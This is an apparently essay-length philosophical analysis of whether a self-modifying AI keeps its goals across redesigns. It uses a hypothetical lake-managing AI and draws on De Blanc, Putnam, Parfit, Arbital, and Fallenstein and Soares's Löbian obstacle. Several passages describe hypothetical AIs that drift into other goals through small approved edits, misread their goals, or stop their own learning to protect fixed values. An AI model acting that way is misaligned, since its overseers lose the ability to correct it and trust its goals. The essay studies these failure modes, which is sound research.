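De Blanc gives the example of an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places in a row. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while every other place has a utility of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

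De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps. The best result from ten runs gives these probabilities:

| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

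The new right end corresponds to the old one and keeps its utility of 1. The middle place has no counterpart in the old corridor, so the map splits it almost evenly between old places 2 and 3. Both had a utility of 0, so the middle place also gets 0. The agent still walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

The split would matter if the agent had a different goal. Suppose it had wanted to stand at old place 3, one step from the right end. That goal was all or nothing, but now new place 4 would have a utility of 1 and the middle place would have 0.496. The agent would give up a guaranteed place in the middle for a bet on reaching place 4 only if its chance of winning was better than about even, a preference that nothing in its old goal implied.

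De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end states, but the middle state comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time and as one of its neighbours about 72 per cent.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and intends it to start a discussion. It works only for models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. The program also found several local optima, pairs of maps that no small change would improve. The agent's resulting goal might depend on which one it stopped at.

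Even with unlimited computing power, the method could still fail, because it chooses the map that best preserves predictions, and two states can be alike for prediction but differ in value. Suppose the lake AI's old model included one state in which the lake was full of native trout and another in which it was full of a lookalike species. If both states had the same causes, effects and sensor readings in the model, a map that swapped them would fit equally well, and the AI might then work to fill the lake with the lookalike species.

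### Which concepts are sure to carry over?

Some concepts are easier to translate than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one model's concepts can always be recovered from another's. They assume that both models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each model has hidden quantities that fully explain how the two parts are connected.

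A hidden quantity in the first model is then guaranteed to be a function of the hidden quantities in the second if and only if it meets two conditions. Given the quantity, observing one part must reveal nothing more about the other, and either part alone must be enough to work out the quantity. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks of the gas are nearly independent, and any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate the temperature.

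The theorem holds because a quantity that can be worked out from either part alone is information the parts share. The second model's hidden quantities account for everything the parts share, so they must contain that quantity. The condition is needed because the second model could use one of the parts itself as its hidden quantity, and anything that couldn't be worked out from that part alone might be lost.

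The number of trout in a lake may come close to meeting these conditions. Two full sonar surveys taken a few days apart will give about the same count but share little other information, because the fish will have moved around. A new world model that predicted the same surveys and explained the connection between them would therefore have to contain enough information to recover the count, even if it had no list of fish.

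The theorem doesn't show the engineer where to find that information, and it doesn't distinguish trout from anything else that looks like trout on the sonar. *Natural Latents* also covers only a single undivided quantity. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* describes Sam Eisenstat's more general theory, which covers models made up of many concepts. In the ideal case, where two models agree exactly, any single observation must determine every concept that bears on it. Few concepts that matter on a lake are likely to meet this condition.

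### Rescuing the utility function

Another approach starts from what the agent values. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that learning what something is made of should not, by default, change how much one values it.

It illustrates this with a species that values warmth for its own sake, whether or not anyone feels it. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members despair because they think this shows that there is no warmth, only moving particles. Others conclude that warmth was moving particles all along, and that warm water is as good as it ever was. This second group has rescued its utility function and still prefers a warm summer to a cold winter.

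The lake AI could do the same. If its new model describes a trout as a self-maintaining collection of cells, it can go on valuing those collections as it valued trout.

A rescue is harder when one old concept turns out to cover two different things. In Arbital's example, the species has always valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as a single thing called warmth. It could decide that both kinds of warmth are valuable, or that only one is.

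Suppose the lake AI's new genetic model shows that some of the fish it has been counting as native trout are hybrids, descended partly from hatchery fish. While it couldn't tell the fish apart, it didn't need to decide whether hybrids count. Now the answer affects whether it should build a barrier across the inflow. With the barrier, the lake would have 7,000 pure native trout and no hybrids. Without it, there would be 5,000 pure natives and 4,500 hybrids. If hybrids count fully, the AI should leave the inflow open and have 9,500 trout. If they don't count at all, it should build the barrier. If a hybrid counts for part of a trout, it should build the barrier only if that part is less than about 44 per cent.

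When a goal rests on a false theory, an agent can sometimes go back to what it valued before it adopted the theory. People once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. When physicists found that heat is the motion of particles, someone who had decided that caloric was what made warmth good could have looked for the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests that it may be better to go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attach them to moving particles. A person can do this because the feelings are still there. An AI whose goal is only a line in a file may have nothing to go back to except its designers' intentions.

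### Does a rescue discover the old goal or choose a new one?

If rescuing the old goal means discovering what it was about all along, there is a fact about whether hybrids count, and a successor that gets this wrong has changed its values. But if it means choosing what the goal will now be about, two successors could treat hybrids differently without either being mistaken.

The best argument for discovery comes from Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different, long chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows the chemistry of these liquids. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could be exact duplicates, with the same thoughts and feelings, but Putnam argues that when they say "water",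 Oscar refers to H₂O and his twin refers to XYZ.

On Putnam's account, people who point to the liquid in a glass and call it water mean anything that is the same liquid as most of what they and others have called water. Scientists may need centuries to find out which liquids those are. An English speaker in 1750 might have called XYZ water and would have been wrong, even though chemists had not yet discovered what the word referred to.

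A speaker can also use a word to refer to something they can't recognise. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because other people can tell them apart. Similarly, if the lake AI uses "native trout" as fish biologists do, their knowledge may settle whether the term includes hybrids, even if the AI has never considered the question.

Putnam's account depends on what makes something the same kind of thing. In *Externalism without Essentialism*, McDowell argues that if substances don't have essences, Putnam lacks a general notion of sameness of substance to guarantee that scientific terms keep their reference when theories change. This problem seems greater with fish than with water. Hybrids may be the same kind as native trout by appearance but a different kind by ancestry, and the AI's old goal may never have favoured either standard.

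Arbital supports the view that a rescue is partly a choice. It compares three agents in the story about heat. The first is confused about whether moving particles can be valuable. The second has stopped caring about warmth and doesn't want to start again. The third values moving particles as it used to value warmth. The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so the first can't choose between them by consistency alone. Arbital also compares the diamond-making AI asking whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to people asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. In both cases, the agent may know all the relevant facts about the parts and still have to decide what to value.

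Both answers seem right about some cases. The lake AI's old goal ranked a lake full of trout above an empty one, so a translation that reversed that ranking would be a mistake, regardless of how the new model represented cells and genes. But if neither the fish the AI had dealt with nor the experts it relied on settled whether to count hybrids, its old goal had no content on that point. A successor would then preserve the old goal equally well whether or not it counted them.

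Letting the AI choose what its goal means would be risky, since it might choose whichever meaning was easiest to satisfy. Arbital suggests that the agent should treat the boundaries of its goal's categories as a historical fact, which its own later decisions can't change. The agent could also ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would then need to find them in the new model.

### Can an engineer read a goal off the successor?

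Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". His argument was about words, but other philosophers extended it to beliefs and desires. If the things a system has dealt with partly determine what its goal is about, an engineer can't identify the goal by examining only the system.

Suppose a distant lake contains a different species that looks and behaves exactly like the native trout, and the lake's owners also call these fish "native trout." Their AI is an exact duplicate of the first one. By Putnam's reasoning, the two AIs have different goals, because each has dealt only with its own fish and people.

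An AI's goal might change even without self-modification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* discusses what would happen if Oscar moved to Twin Earth. At first, he would still think about H₂O and mistake XYZ for it. After long enough, it seems, his thoughts would come to be about XYZ, and he would never notice the change. If the owners moved the first AI to the distant lake and left it there for years, its goal might likewise come to be about the other fish.

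In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Donald Davidson (1987) imagines that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. This replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson says that Swampman means nothing by his words, has no thoughts, and can't recognise the friends because he has never met them. Davidson adds that an artificial creature could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right kind of causal history.

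If lightning assembled a duplicate of the lake AI, the duplicate would run the pumps correctly from the first minute and keep the trout as safe as the original does. Under the functionalist criterion, it would have the lake AI's values at once. On Davidson's view, it would have no goal about trout until it had interacted with some.

A symbol can get its reference from a history that doesn't include the original system. For example, a team that had studied trout could train a new AI on data about trout, and the AI's symbols would then refer to trout. Whether a successor's values must also descend from the original's is a separate question.

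### The internalist reply

Internalists hold that at least some mental content depends only on what is inside the system. One of their main arguments is that people act because of what they believe and want, so the content of those beliefs and desires should help explain their behaviour. But a distant fact about chemistry can affect Oscar's behaviour only by affecting something inside him. Oscar and his twin would behave the same way in the same surroundings, so the content that explains their behaviour should be the same too.

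The philosopher Tyler Burge replies that a thing's causal powers can depend on its normal surroundings. A heart and an organ that pumps waste might be so alike that a surgeon could swap them, but we could still reasonably treat them as different kinds of organ.

Many internalists accept that ordinary content depends on the environment but argue that there is also "narrow" content, which exact duplicates must share. One proposal treats narrow content as a function that takes a context, including how someone acquired a concept, and gives what the concept refers to in that context. Oscar and his twin have the same function, which gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objects that such a function isn't content, because it is neither true nor false of anything without a context.

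For the lake's owners, narrow content is useful but incomplete. Suppose both AIs learn that the two lakes hold different species, and each can save the fish in only one lake. If each wants to save the kind of fish it has always looked after, the first will save the native trout and its duplicate will save the lookalikes. An internalist can say that they are applying the same goal in different contexts. But an owner who wants native trout to survive needs to know which AI is which, and has to look at their histories to find out.

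If a successor stays on the same lake, with the same fish and the same experts, the two sides will usually agree about what its goal refers to. Their disagreement matters more if the owners move the AI, replace its training data or build a successor from records of another lake.

### What the content criterion implies for the lake successors

Successor A fails because the sentence in its file has no effect on its choices. The sentence still means the same thing to anyone who reads it, but it doesn't express a goal that A has.

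Successor C passes because it represents living native trout, ranks outcomes as the original did, and uses that ranking to choose. Its symbols refer to trout because its builders and their data were connected to trout.

Successor D represents its goal clearly and acts on it, but the goal is fishing revenue. The early edit that stopped counting small trout changed the goal's content, because the old goal already gave value to small trout. Some of D's edits, including this one, might have looked like translations at the time, since leaving out small trout could have passed for a more practical way to measure the same thing.

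B is the hardest to judge. It has no goal sentence, but the content criterion doesn't require one. If some pattern in B's network represents living trout, and B chooses plans because they lead to more living trout, it has the original's goal in a new form. If the network only follows a compact rule linking sensor readings to actions, and nothing in it represents trout, B fails the criterion even though it always makes the right choice. To find out, an engineer could look for a pattern that tracks trout even when oxygen levels don't, then alter that pattern and see whether B's plans change to match.

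## Does it matter how the new values came from the old ones?

Successor C has the lake AI's goal and makes the same choices, so it meets both the functionalist and content criteria. But the match is a coincidence, because the team that built C had no connection with the lake AI. If the lake AI had cared about carp, C would still care about trout.

Under the causal-lineage criterion, a successor keeps the original's values only if its values came from the original's through the right kind of process. C therefore doesn't keep them, however well it looks after the lake.

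Some kinds of descent from the old system don't preserve its values. A thief could copy the lake AI's network and retrain it to advertise fishing tackle. Most of the new system's structure would come from the lake AI, but concern for trout would have played no part in producing its goal.

### Three kinds of cause

Parfit distinguishes three versions of the psychological theory of identity by the cause they require. The narrow version requires the normal cause, the wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause.

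He illustrates the narrow version with an example about memory. A fall knocks a climber unconscious, and his companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years later, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He may well have heard it, but this isn't a real memory, because it comes from the companion's story rather than from the experience in the normal way.

Similarly, suppose a power failure wipes the lake AI's goal file and an engineer types the sentence back in from memory. The narrow version would probably exclude the restored goal. The wide version would include it if engineers usually get such sentences right, and the widest would include it even if she only half remembered the sentence and got it right by luck. C fails under all three, at least on the natural reading that some cause must link the earlier mind to the later one.

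The narrow version is hard to apply to an AI. A person's character normally changes through deliberate effort, ageing and experience. Parfit contrasts these causes with direct tampering with the brain, which would break continuity of character if it produced radical and unwanted changes. But a self-modifying AI normally changes by tampering directly with itself. It may be more useful here to ask whether a change was unwanted than whether its cause was normal, although someone then has to decide whose wishes count.

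Parfit argues that when a person cares about his own future, any cause of psychological continuity is good enough. He compares an unreliable cause to a treatment that usually does nothing but sometimes cures a disease completely. The few patients it cures are as healthy as if it always worked. If a copying program garbles the lake AI's goal nine times out of ten, the trout are as safe with an intact copy as they would be if the program never failed. But a patient can usually find out whether he has recovered, while the lake's owners may never be sure whether their copy is intact, so the program's reliability still matters to them after the copying is done.

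### What would an unrelated twin lack?

Suppose C and an upgraded copy of the lake AI would run the lake equally well, and the owners can choose between them. They might prefer the copy for several reasons, which are easy to confuse.

History helps determine what a goal refers to. C's own history does this for C's goal, but differences could still appear in unusual cases. If the lake AI learned the term from owners who count hybrids, and C learned it from biologists who don't, they would agree about every fish until a hybrid appeared. The owners could prevent this by teaching C how they use the term, so a goal can refer to the right things without having come from the original goal.

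An AI's descent from the original is also evidence that their values will match in situations nobody has tested. Suppose that one in five AIs from unrelated teams has exactly the lake AI's goal, and that an AI with some other goal has an even chance of passing all the engineer's tests. If C passes, the chance that it has the right goal rises only to one in three. If she instead tests a copy made by a process that preserves the goal 99 times in 100, and it passes, the chance is about 99.5 per cent.

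This is a good practical reason to prefer the copy, but it depends on what the process copies. A program that faithfully copies the goal file could still produce Successor A, which has the text but ignores it. If the engineer knew everything about C's dispositions and goal, its ancestry would give her no further reason to expect it to fail the trout.

How the new values came about does matter for responsibility. Suppose the lake AI promised a farmer downstream that it would release water every August. C promised nothing, but the farmer could reasonably hold D to the agreement, since D is the same system after fifty edits. Parfit makes a similar claim about people. If a criminal divided into two, both of the resulting people could deserve punishment for the crime. He also thinks that responsibility weakens as psychological connectedness does. In his example, a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize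 winner confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, and may no longer deserve punishment.

Memories and intentions contribute to this connectedness, as values do. So D may owe the farmer water even though it no longer has the lake AI's values, while C may have those values and owe nothing. Lineage matters in deciding who is bound by a promise, but that doesn't make it part of what it means to keep one's values.

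Finally, descent may be part of what "preserve" means. Suppose a flood destroys the only copy of a village's soup recipe, and a cook on another continent happens to invent the same soup. People can still eat it, but nobody has preserved the recipe. In that sense the causal-lineage criterion is right about C. After C arrives, the same values are present at the lake as before, but nothing has preserved them.

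How much this matters depends on what someone cares about. Parfit thinks it may not be irrational to want to keep one's own wedding ring rather than an exact duplicate, and owners could feel the same about their AI. The lake AI's goal is living trout, and C will keep them alive, so it has no such attachment. An AI whose goal was to pass on its founders' teaching would lose more if an unrelated system happened to teach the same things.

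### Fifty approvals

D has the history that C lacks, yet it maximises fishing revenue, so descent with approval at every step is not enough to preserve values.

*Preference stability*, a wiki page on the LessWrong forum, describes the simplest version of a thought experiment about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then commit murder, and he judges those murders by his current values.

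In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander changes the offer so that each pill lowers Gandhi's reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent and comes with a million dollars, which he could give to charity. A Gandhi with 99 per cent of his reluctance is still a pacifist, so he takes the pill. After careful thought he might take five pills and stop, if 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals.

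But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has already taken five, so he cares slightly less about pacifism than the original did and doesn't much mind going down to 90 per cent. If each pill takes away one point, and every version is comfortable with a drop of five points from its own level, a hundred pills leave him with $100 million and no reluctance to kill, even though no version agreed to a drop of more than five points.

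If Gandhi foresees all this, he has a reason to refuse even the first pill. An agent that predicts its successor's choices and judges them by its present values would have the same kind of reason to refuse a first modification. But by refusing, Gandhi gives up a million dollars to avoid a very small change in his values. Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary stopping point that Gandhi commits himself to in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

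Relying on the friend is safer, since the Gandhi at 95 per cent would like to move the fence to 90. For an AI that can rewrite its own code, a promise stored in that code may be no harder to change than the rest of it. The lake AI would need something outside its control, such as a rule that the owners must approve any edit that takes it past a stated limit.

In *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggests trying out each major change in isolation, undoing it, and then letting the unmodified version decide whether to adopt it. Another points out that a short trial would catch an obvious blunder, but only a long one would reveal drift that builds up over thousands of steps. In D's case, each edit could pass a short trial, but a trial of all fifty together would show the unmodified D that the result sells its trout to the highest bidder.

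### Whose approval counts?

A change is endorsed if the agent approves of it under the values it holds at a stated time. In Gandhi's case, whether the change is endorsed depends on which time one picks.

| Who judges | What he judges | Five pills | A hundred pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Gandhi | The whole change | Approves | Rejects |
| Each Gandhi in turn | The next pill | Approves | Approves |
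| The final Gandhi | The whole change | Approves | Approves |

The final version's approval is nearly useless as a test, because almost any stable goal leads an agent to approve of having it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, imagines an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it reflects on this goal, it approves, because having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes. If the lake AI turned into this system, it would be as content with its values as a successor that still cared about trout.

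A successor's approval is evidence that its values were preserved only if successors that kept their values are more likely to approve than successors that lost them. Suppose 98 per cent of the first group and 97 per cent of the second would approve. An engineer who began with even odds would be 50.3 per cent confident that the values were preserved after hearing a successor approve. She would learn more from disapproval, since a successor that regrets what it has become may have lost something it valued.

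Ordinary tastes show the same pattern. A participant in the LessWrong discussion observes that most people dislike blue cheese at first, but some keep eating it until they enjoy it. They are glad they did, while people who never persisted don't miss it. Both groups approve of their tastes, so approval can't show which group, if either, made a mistake.

The original's approval is a much better test, but giving the original a simple veto can be too strict. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines a series of versions of himself that begins with a wish to be more altruistic. Their concern spreads from sentient creatures to all living things, and by the seventh version it extends to objects. Some commenters think the first step was the mistake, because "more altruism" was too vague about what to preserve. One blames the last step, since the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them.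 Another argues that the first version shouldn't get a vote on the result until he has gone through all the arguments that led to it.

Another commenter notes that if the original can veto any result it finds objectionable, a committed racist will never accept values that aren't racist, even if better information and clearer thinking would lead there. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the final values within two or three steps of the original's. This limit could later be raised or lowered if a version with values inside it approved. Someone else suggests letting the first and seventh versions argue, and keeping the change if the first is convinced. But the later version might win by manipulation, especially if it is much more intelligent.

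Approval by the original can also be too lenient a test. *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (Barrette, 2008) describes a Jewish man during the Holocaust who can save his family only by convincing the Nazis that he is one of them. He can't lie convincingly, so he makes himself into a real Nazi. He chooses this out of love for his family, but afterwards he no longer identifies with them. He approved of the change because of his original values, yet it destroyed those values. The lake AI could likewise approve of the clear-water successor as a means of keeping more trout alive.

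The original AI therefore has to accept the new values as values, not just agree that installing them would be useful. It should also know what the later version knows when it judges them, or it may reject a conclusion that its own values support.

Barrette prefers a test based on Robert Nozick's theory of value. On this test, a person survives a radical change to the extent that the change increases value, which Nozick understands as unity among a thing's diverse parts. Malcolm X went from petty crime to leading a movement, and Saul from persecuting Christians to preaching Christianity. Barrette thinks both remained themselves, partly because their earlier lives gave them reasons for what they came to care about, whereas the man who became a Nazi has no such connection to his past.

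That difference seems real, but a convert can often make the past appear to lead to the present. D could truthfully report that permits funded the hatchery, that the hatchery helped the trout, and that its interest in revenue grew from there. If D decides whether this story makes sense of its history, the test again depends on the final version's approval.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit gives a human example of someone who distrusts his own later approval. A young Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think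 that he no longer exists.

In middle age the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit gives the similar case of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The case is different when someone has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes, because addiction may cloud his judgement when he begs for one. The Russian is thinking clearly, but Parfit suggests that the wife can still regard herself as bound, because she made her promise to an earlier self who no longer exists and can't release her.

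Parfit uses "successive selves" to describe large changes within one life, much as historians divide a nation's past into periods, so the wife does not have to think that her husband has literally died. The example shows that a later version's consent need not settle whether it has remained faithful to the earlier one. It does not show that earlier values always have more authority than later ones.

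The reason for the husband's change of mind matters too. Parfit supposes that his ideals simply fade. Suppose instead that the husband had discovered a flaw in the document that would give the land to moneylenders rather than the peasants. Then the young man's own ideals would favour revoking it, and his wife could do so without betraying him, whatever the exact words of her promise.

### Development and drift

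Value drift is change that no earlier version of the agent aimed at or would accept. Other changes are better described as development, because they come from something already in its earlier values.

Learning facts is the clearest case of a change that can preserve an agent's values. Someone who wants to eat at a Chinese restaurant and finds it closed will change plans but not values. Learning can also change what an agent pursues for its own sake, if the agent was uncertain about its goal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of someone who loves orange juice and then discovers that many brands taste awful. One can describe this person as having believed that orange juice had high utility and then revised that belief.

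An agent like this can welcome information that will change its goal. Suppose the lake AI is deciding whether to build the barrier against hybrids, and thinks there is an even chance that hybrids count. If it leaves the inflow open, the lake will have 9,500 fish that count if hybrids do and 5,000 if they don't, for an expected 7,250. With the barrier, it will have 7,000 either way. If the AI has to act at once, it will leave the inflow open. If it can first find out what the owners meant, it will leave the inflow open if hybrids count and build the barrier if they don't. That raises the expected number to 8,250, so by its present standards it gains an expected 1,000 fish by learning the answer first.

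This AI treats its goal as something it could be wrong about, unlike the realistic agent, which treated the weights it gave to trout and frogs as final and stopped its own learning to protect them.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that nearly all changes in taste are like this. In this participant's view, people want things because they expect to get something from them, and preventing "drift" means refusing to notice when they don't get it. Another replies that although new knowledge always changes a mind, a mind can also change without it, since a random change to a connection in the brain could alter what someone wants. This reply is hard to dispute for software, because an engineer can change a number in the lake AI's utility function without giving it any information.

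Making conflicting values consistent can also count as development. Suppose the lake AI treats one frog as worth three trout in winter and two in spring, for no reason it can find. In winter it gives up 290 trout to save 100 frogs, and in spring it gives up 100 frogs to save 210 trout. It ends with the same number of frogs and 80 fewer trout. By its own standards that is a waste, so it has a reason to settle on one rate.

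It could choose any rate between two and three and stay close to its old values. A rate of fifty trout to a frog would be just as consistent, but nothing in its old values supports it. Consistency gives the AI a reason to change but doesn't determine which change it should make, and a drifting system can become more consistent at every step. D cares about only one thing, so it is perfectly consistent.

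An agent can also change its values because it has preferences about them. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, along with all his memories of a wretched life. This greatly reduces his psychological connectedness, but he thinks the improvement outweighs the loss. He would deeply regret it, however, if he gradually stopped loving the people he now loves, even without any break in continuity.

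In the same way, the lake AI might notice that it favours trout in the bays where its sensors work best, wish that it didn't, and remove the bias. The wish has to come from the original AI or from a later version whose development the original would accept. Otherwise, if an intermediate version of D wished it cared more about permit income, further drift in that direction would count as development just because that version wanted it.

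### Should reflection be free to change values?

An owner might want an AI's values to improve as well as to last. Some people who accepted slavery later came to reject it, and few people now would wish that those people had protected their original values better. A participant in the LessWrong discussion says that an ancient Roman should stay open to abolishing slavery, however strange the idea seemed at first. The participant would still want safeguards against abhorrent outcomes, but ones that a later self could remove by persuading the earlier self.

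Mistakes could be very harmful if nobody could correct them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could pursue fixed values for at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. The origins of people's values give some reason for caution about fixing them so firmly. Some arguments challenge values on the basis of their evolutionary origins, and Dale and Saad (2024) examine what these arguments imply for AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Parfit is more moderate. He thinks an evolutionary explanation neither supports nor undermines an attitude, but that if evolution would have given everyone the attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no evidence in its favour.

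Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a theory on which asking what is right means asking where a person's present way of making decisions would lead if they knew more and had improved in other similar ways. The values they would reach through such reflection can have more authority than the ones they hold now. A stronger hope is that reason itself leads to good values. According to a summary of David Chalmers's *The Singularity*, if Kant was right about reason and morality and Hume was wrong, a more rational machine will have better values, although people will have less control over them.

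Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that reflects on its values would probably not end up with the ones humans want. An AI has to use its current preferences to choose its next ones, so if it starts with alien preferences, it will very likely end with alien preferences. They compare this with human evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes. When people reflect on their lives, most would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics, because they judge by what they care about, not by what evolution selected for.

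*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, applies this to self-improvement. An AI will fix whatever it counts as a flaw. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't care about caring about it either, so it won't see the lack as a flaw. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined will probably become more dangerous, not kinder. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could trick an AI into improving itself by convincing it that its motives were already good, because an AI able to rebuild itself around human values could probably see through the trick.

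Even good traits might not survive reflection. Suppose training gives an AI something like curiosity. If it values curiosity only because exploring is useful, it may replace the impulse with an explicit calculation of how much each new piece of information is worth. Humans tend to be fond of their curiosity and would resist losing it, but an AI may not be attached to its own. The replacement would count as development by the AI's own standards, but people who hoped it would keep finding the world interesting would consider it a loss.

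This argument doesn't refute Kant, since a defender can say that the serial killer is still not rational enough. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who would rely on reason alone to correct an AI's values. The argument is weaker when applied to an AI that already has some concern for people and wants to correct its own moral mistakes, because such an AI could improve by reflecting, as some people do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the result of this reflection depends heavily on where it starts. They know people who trace their personal philosophy to a single thought on one day in early childhood, and who doubt that the same thought would have come to them later or had the same effect. Small differences between two self-modifying AIs could likewise lead them to very different values.

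It would also be a problem if the starting values had too little effect on the result. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* imagines ten trillion sets of starting values that all lead to one of a thousand endpoints. The endpoint would then depend more on the method of reflection than on the original values. Another commenter sees nothing wrong with this, because there may be far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. That may be a good reply if the aim is to find the best values. But if an AI that cared about trout ends up maximising fishing revenue, and would have done the same had it started with carp or frogs, its concern for trout has had almost no influence on what it now wants.

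## Can an agent verify that its redesigned version keeps its values?

Even if the lake AI knows exactly which values it wants to preserve, it still has to find out whether a proposed successor would preserve them. Salib expects a prudent AI not to improve itself until it can tell. Predicting what the successor would do in every situation doesn't work as a check when the successor is more capable than the system checking it.

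### Reasoning about a smarter successor

If the lake AI could work out every choice a better planner would make, it could make those choices itself and wouldn't need the planner. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises work in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle. An agent therefore has to reason about its smarter successors in general terms, which they call Vingean reflection. A weak chess player reasons similarly when she bets on a grandmaster. She can't predict the moves, but she knows that the grandmaster wants to win and chooses moves well.

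The usual model of a rational agent doesn't satisfy this principle. An agent that maximises expected utility assesses a successor by adding up the results of the successor's actions after each possible observation, so it has to know what those actions would be. Fallenstein and Soares therefore study agents that rely on formal proofs, since one proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them. They thought real systems were unlikely to act on proofs alone, but considered proofs the best formal model of general reasoning available.

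Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed such an agent in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes his Gödel machine as able to rewrite any part of its own code once an internal proof searcher shows that the rewrite would help.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyses a similar but simpler design. The agent has a fallback action, such as leaving the pumps as they are, and a component called the suggester, which looks for something better. The suggester must supply a proof that its proposal has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent acts on the proposal if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the fallback. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because the agent checks every proof. The suggester can propose installing a successor in the same way as any other action.

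### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle such agents face when they try to approve successors like themselves. Suppose the lake AI wants a faster suggester but will keep the rest of its design, including its formal theory T (the axioms and rules it uses for proofs). T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Here, an action is safe if it is at least as good for the trout as the fallback.

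1. The lake AI acts only on what T proves safe, so it needs a proof in T that installing the successor is safe.
2. The successor will follow the same rule. By reading its code, the lake AI can prove that everything the successor does will be either the fallback or an action that T proves safe.
3. The lake AI can't list those actions, because the new suggester may find some that it would never think of. It needs a general statement that, for every action, if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.
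4. Löb's theorem says that a theory like T can prove "if T proves this sentence, then the sentence is true" only if it can already prove the sentence itself.
5. T can therefore prove the general statement only if it can already prove that every action is safe, including opening the sluice gate and draining the lake. If T proves only true things, it can't prove that, so the lake AI can't approve the successor in this way.

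Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add "not φ" to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory can prove that T does not prove φ. Adding "not φ" produces a contradiction only if T proves φ, so the enlarged theory can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

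The obstacle arises only because the lake AI has to reason about its successor's actions in general terms. If it knew that the successor would run the pumps at half speed on 3 March, it could look for a proof that this was safe, and if it found one, it wouldn't need to trust the successor's proof. It can trust the successor's proof about an action only when it could have proved the same thing itself, but the upgrade was meant to produce a system that could do more.

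Gödel machines face the same obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares identify another. A Gödel machine has to prove that rewriting itself is better than staying the same. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. The machine therefore can't rule out that its unmodified self might find a proof that relies on an inconsistency and happens to lead to the best possible action. So it can't prove that any rewrite would do strictly better than no rewrite.

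### The danger of trusting a successor too much

If designers gave the agent an axiom saying that whatever its own theory proves is true, the resulting theory would be inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares show with a simple example how badly an agent could behave if it trusted itself in this way.

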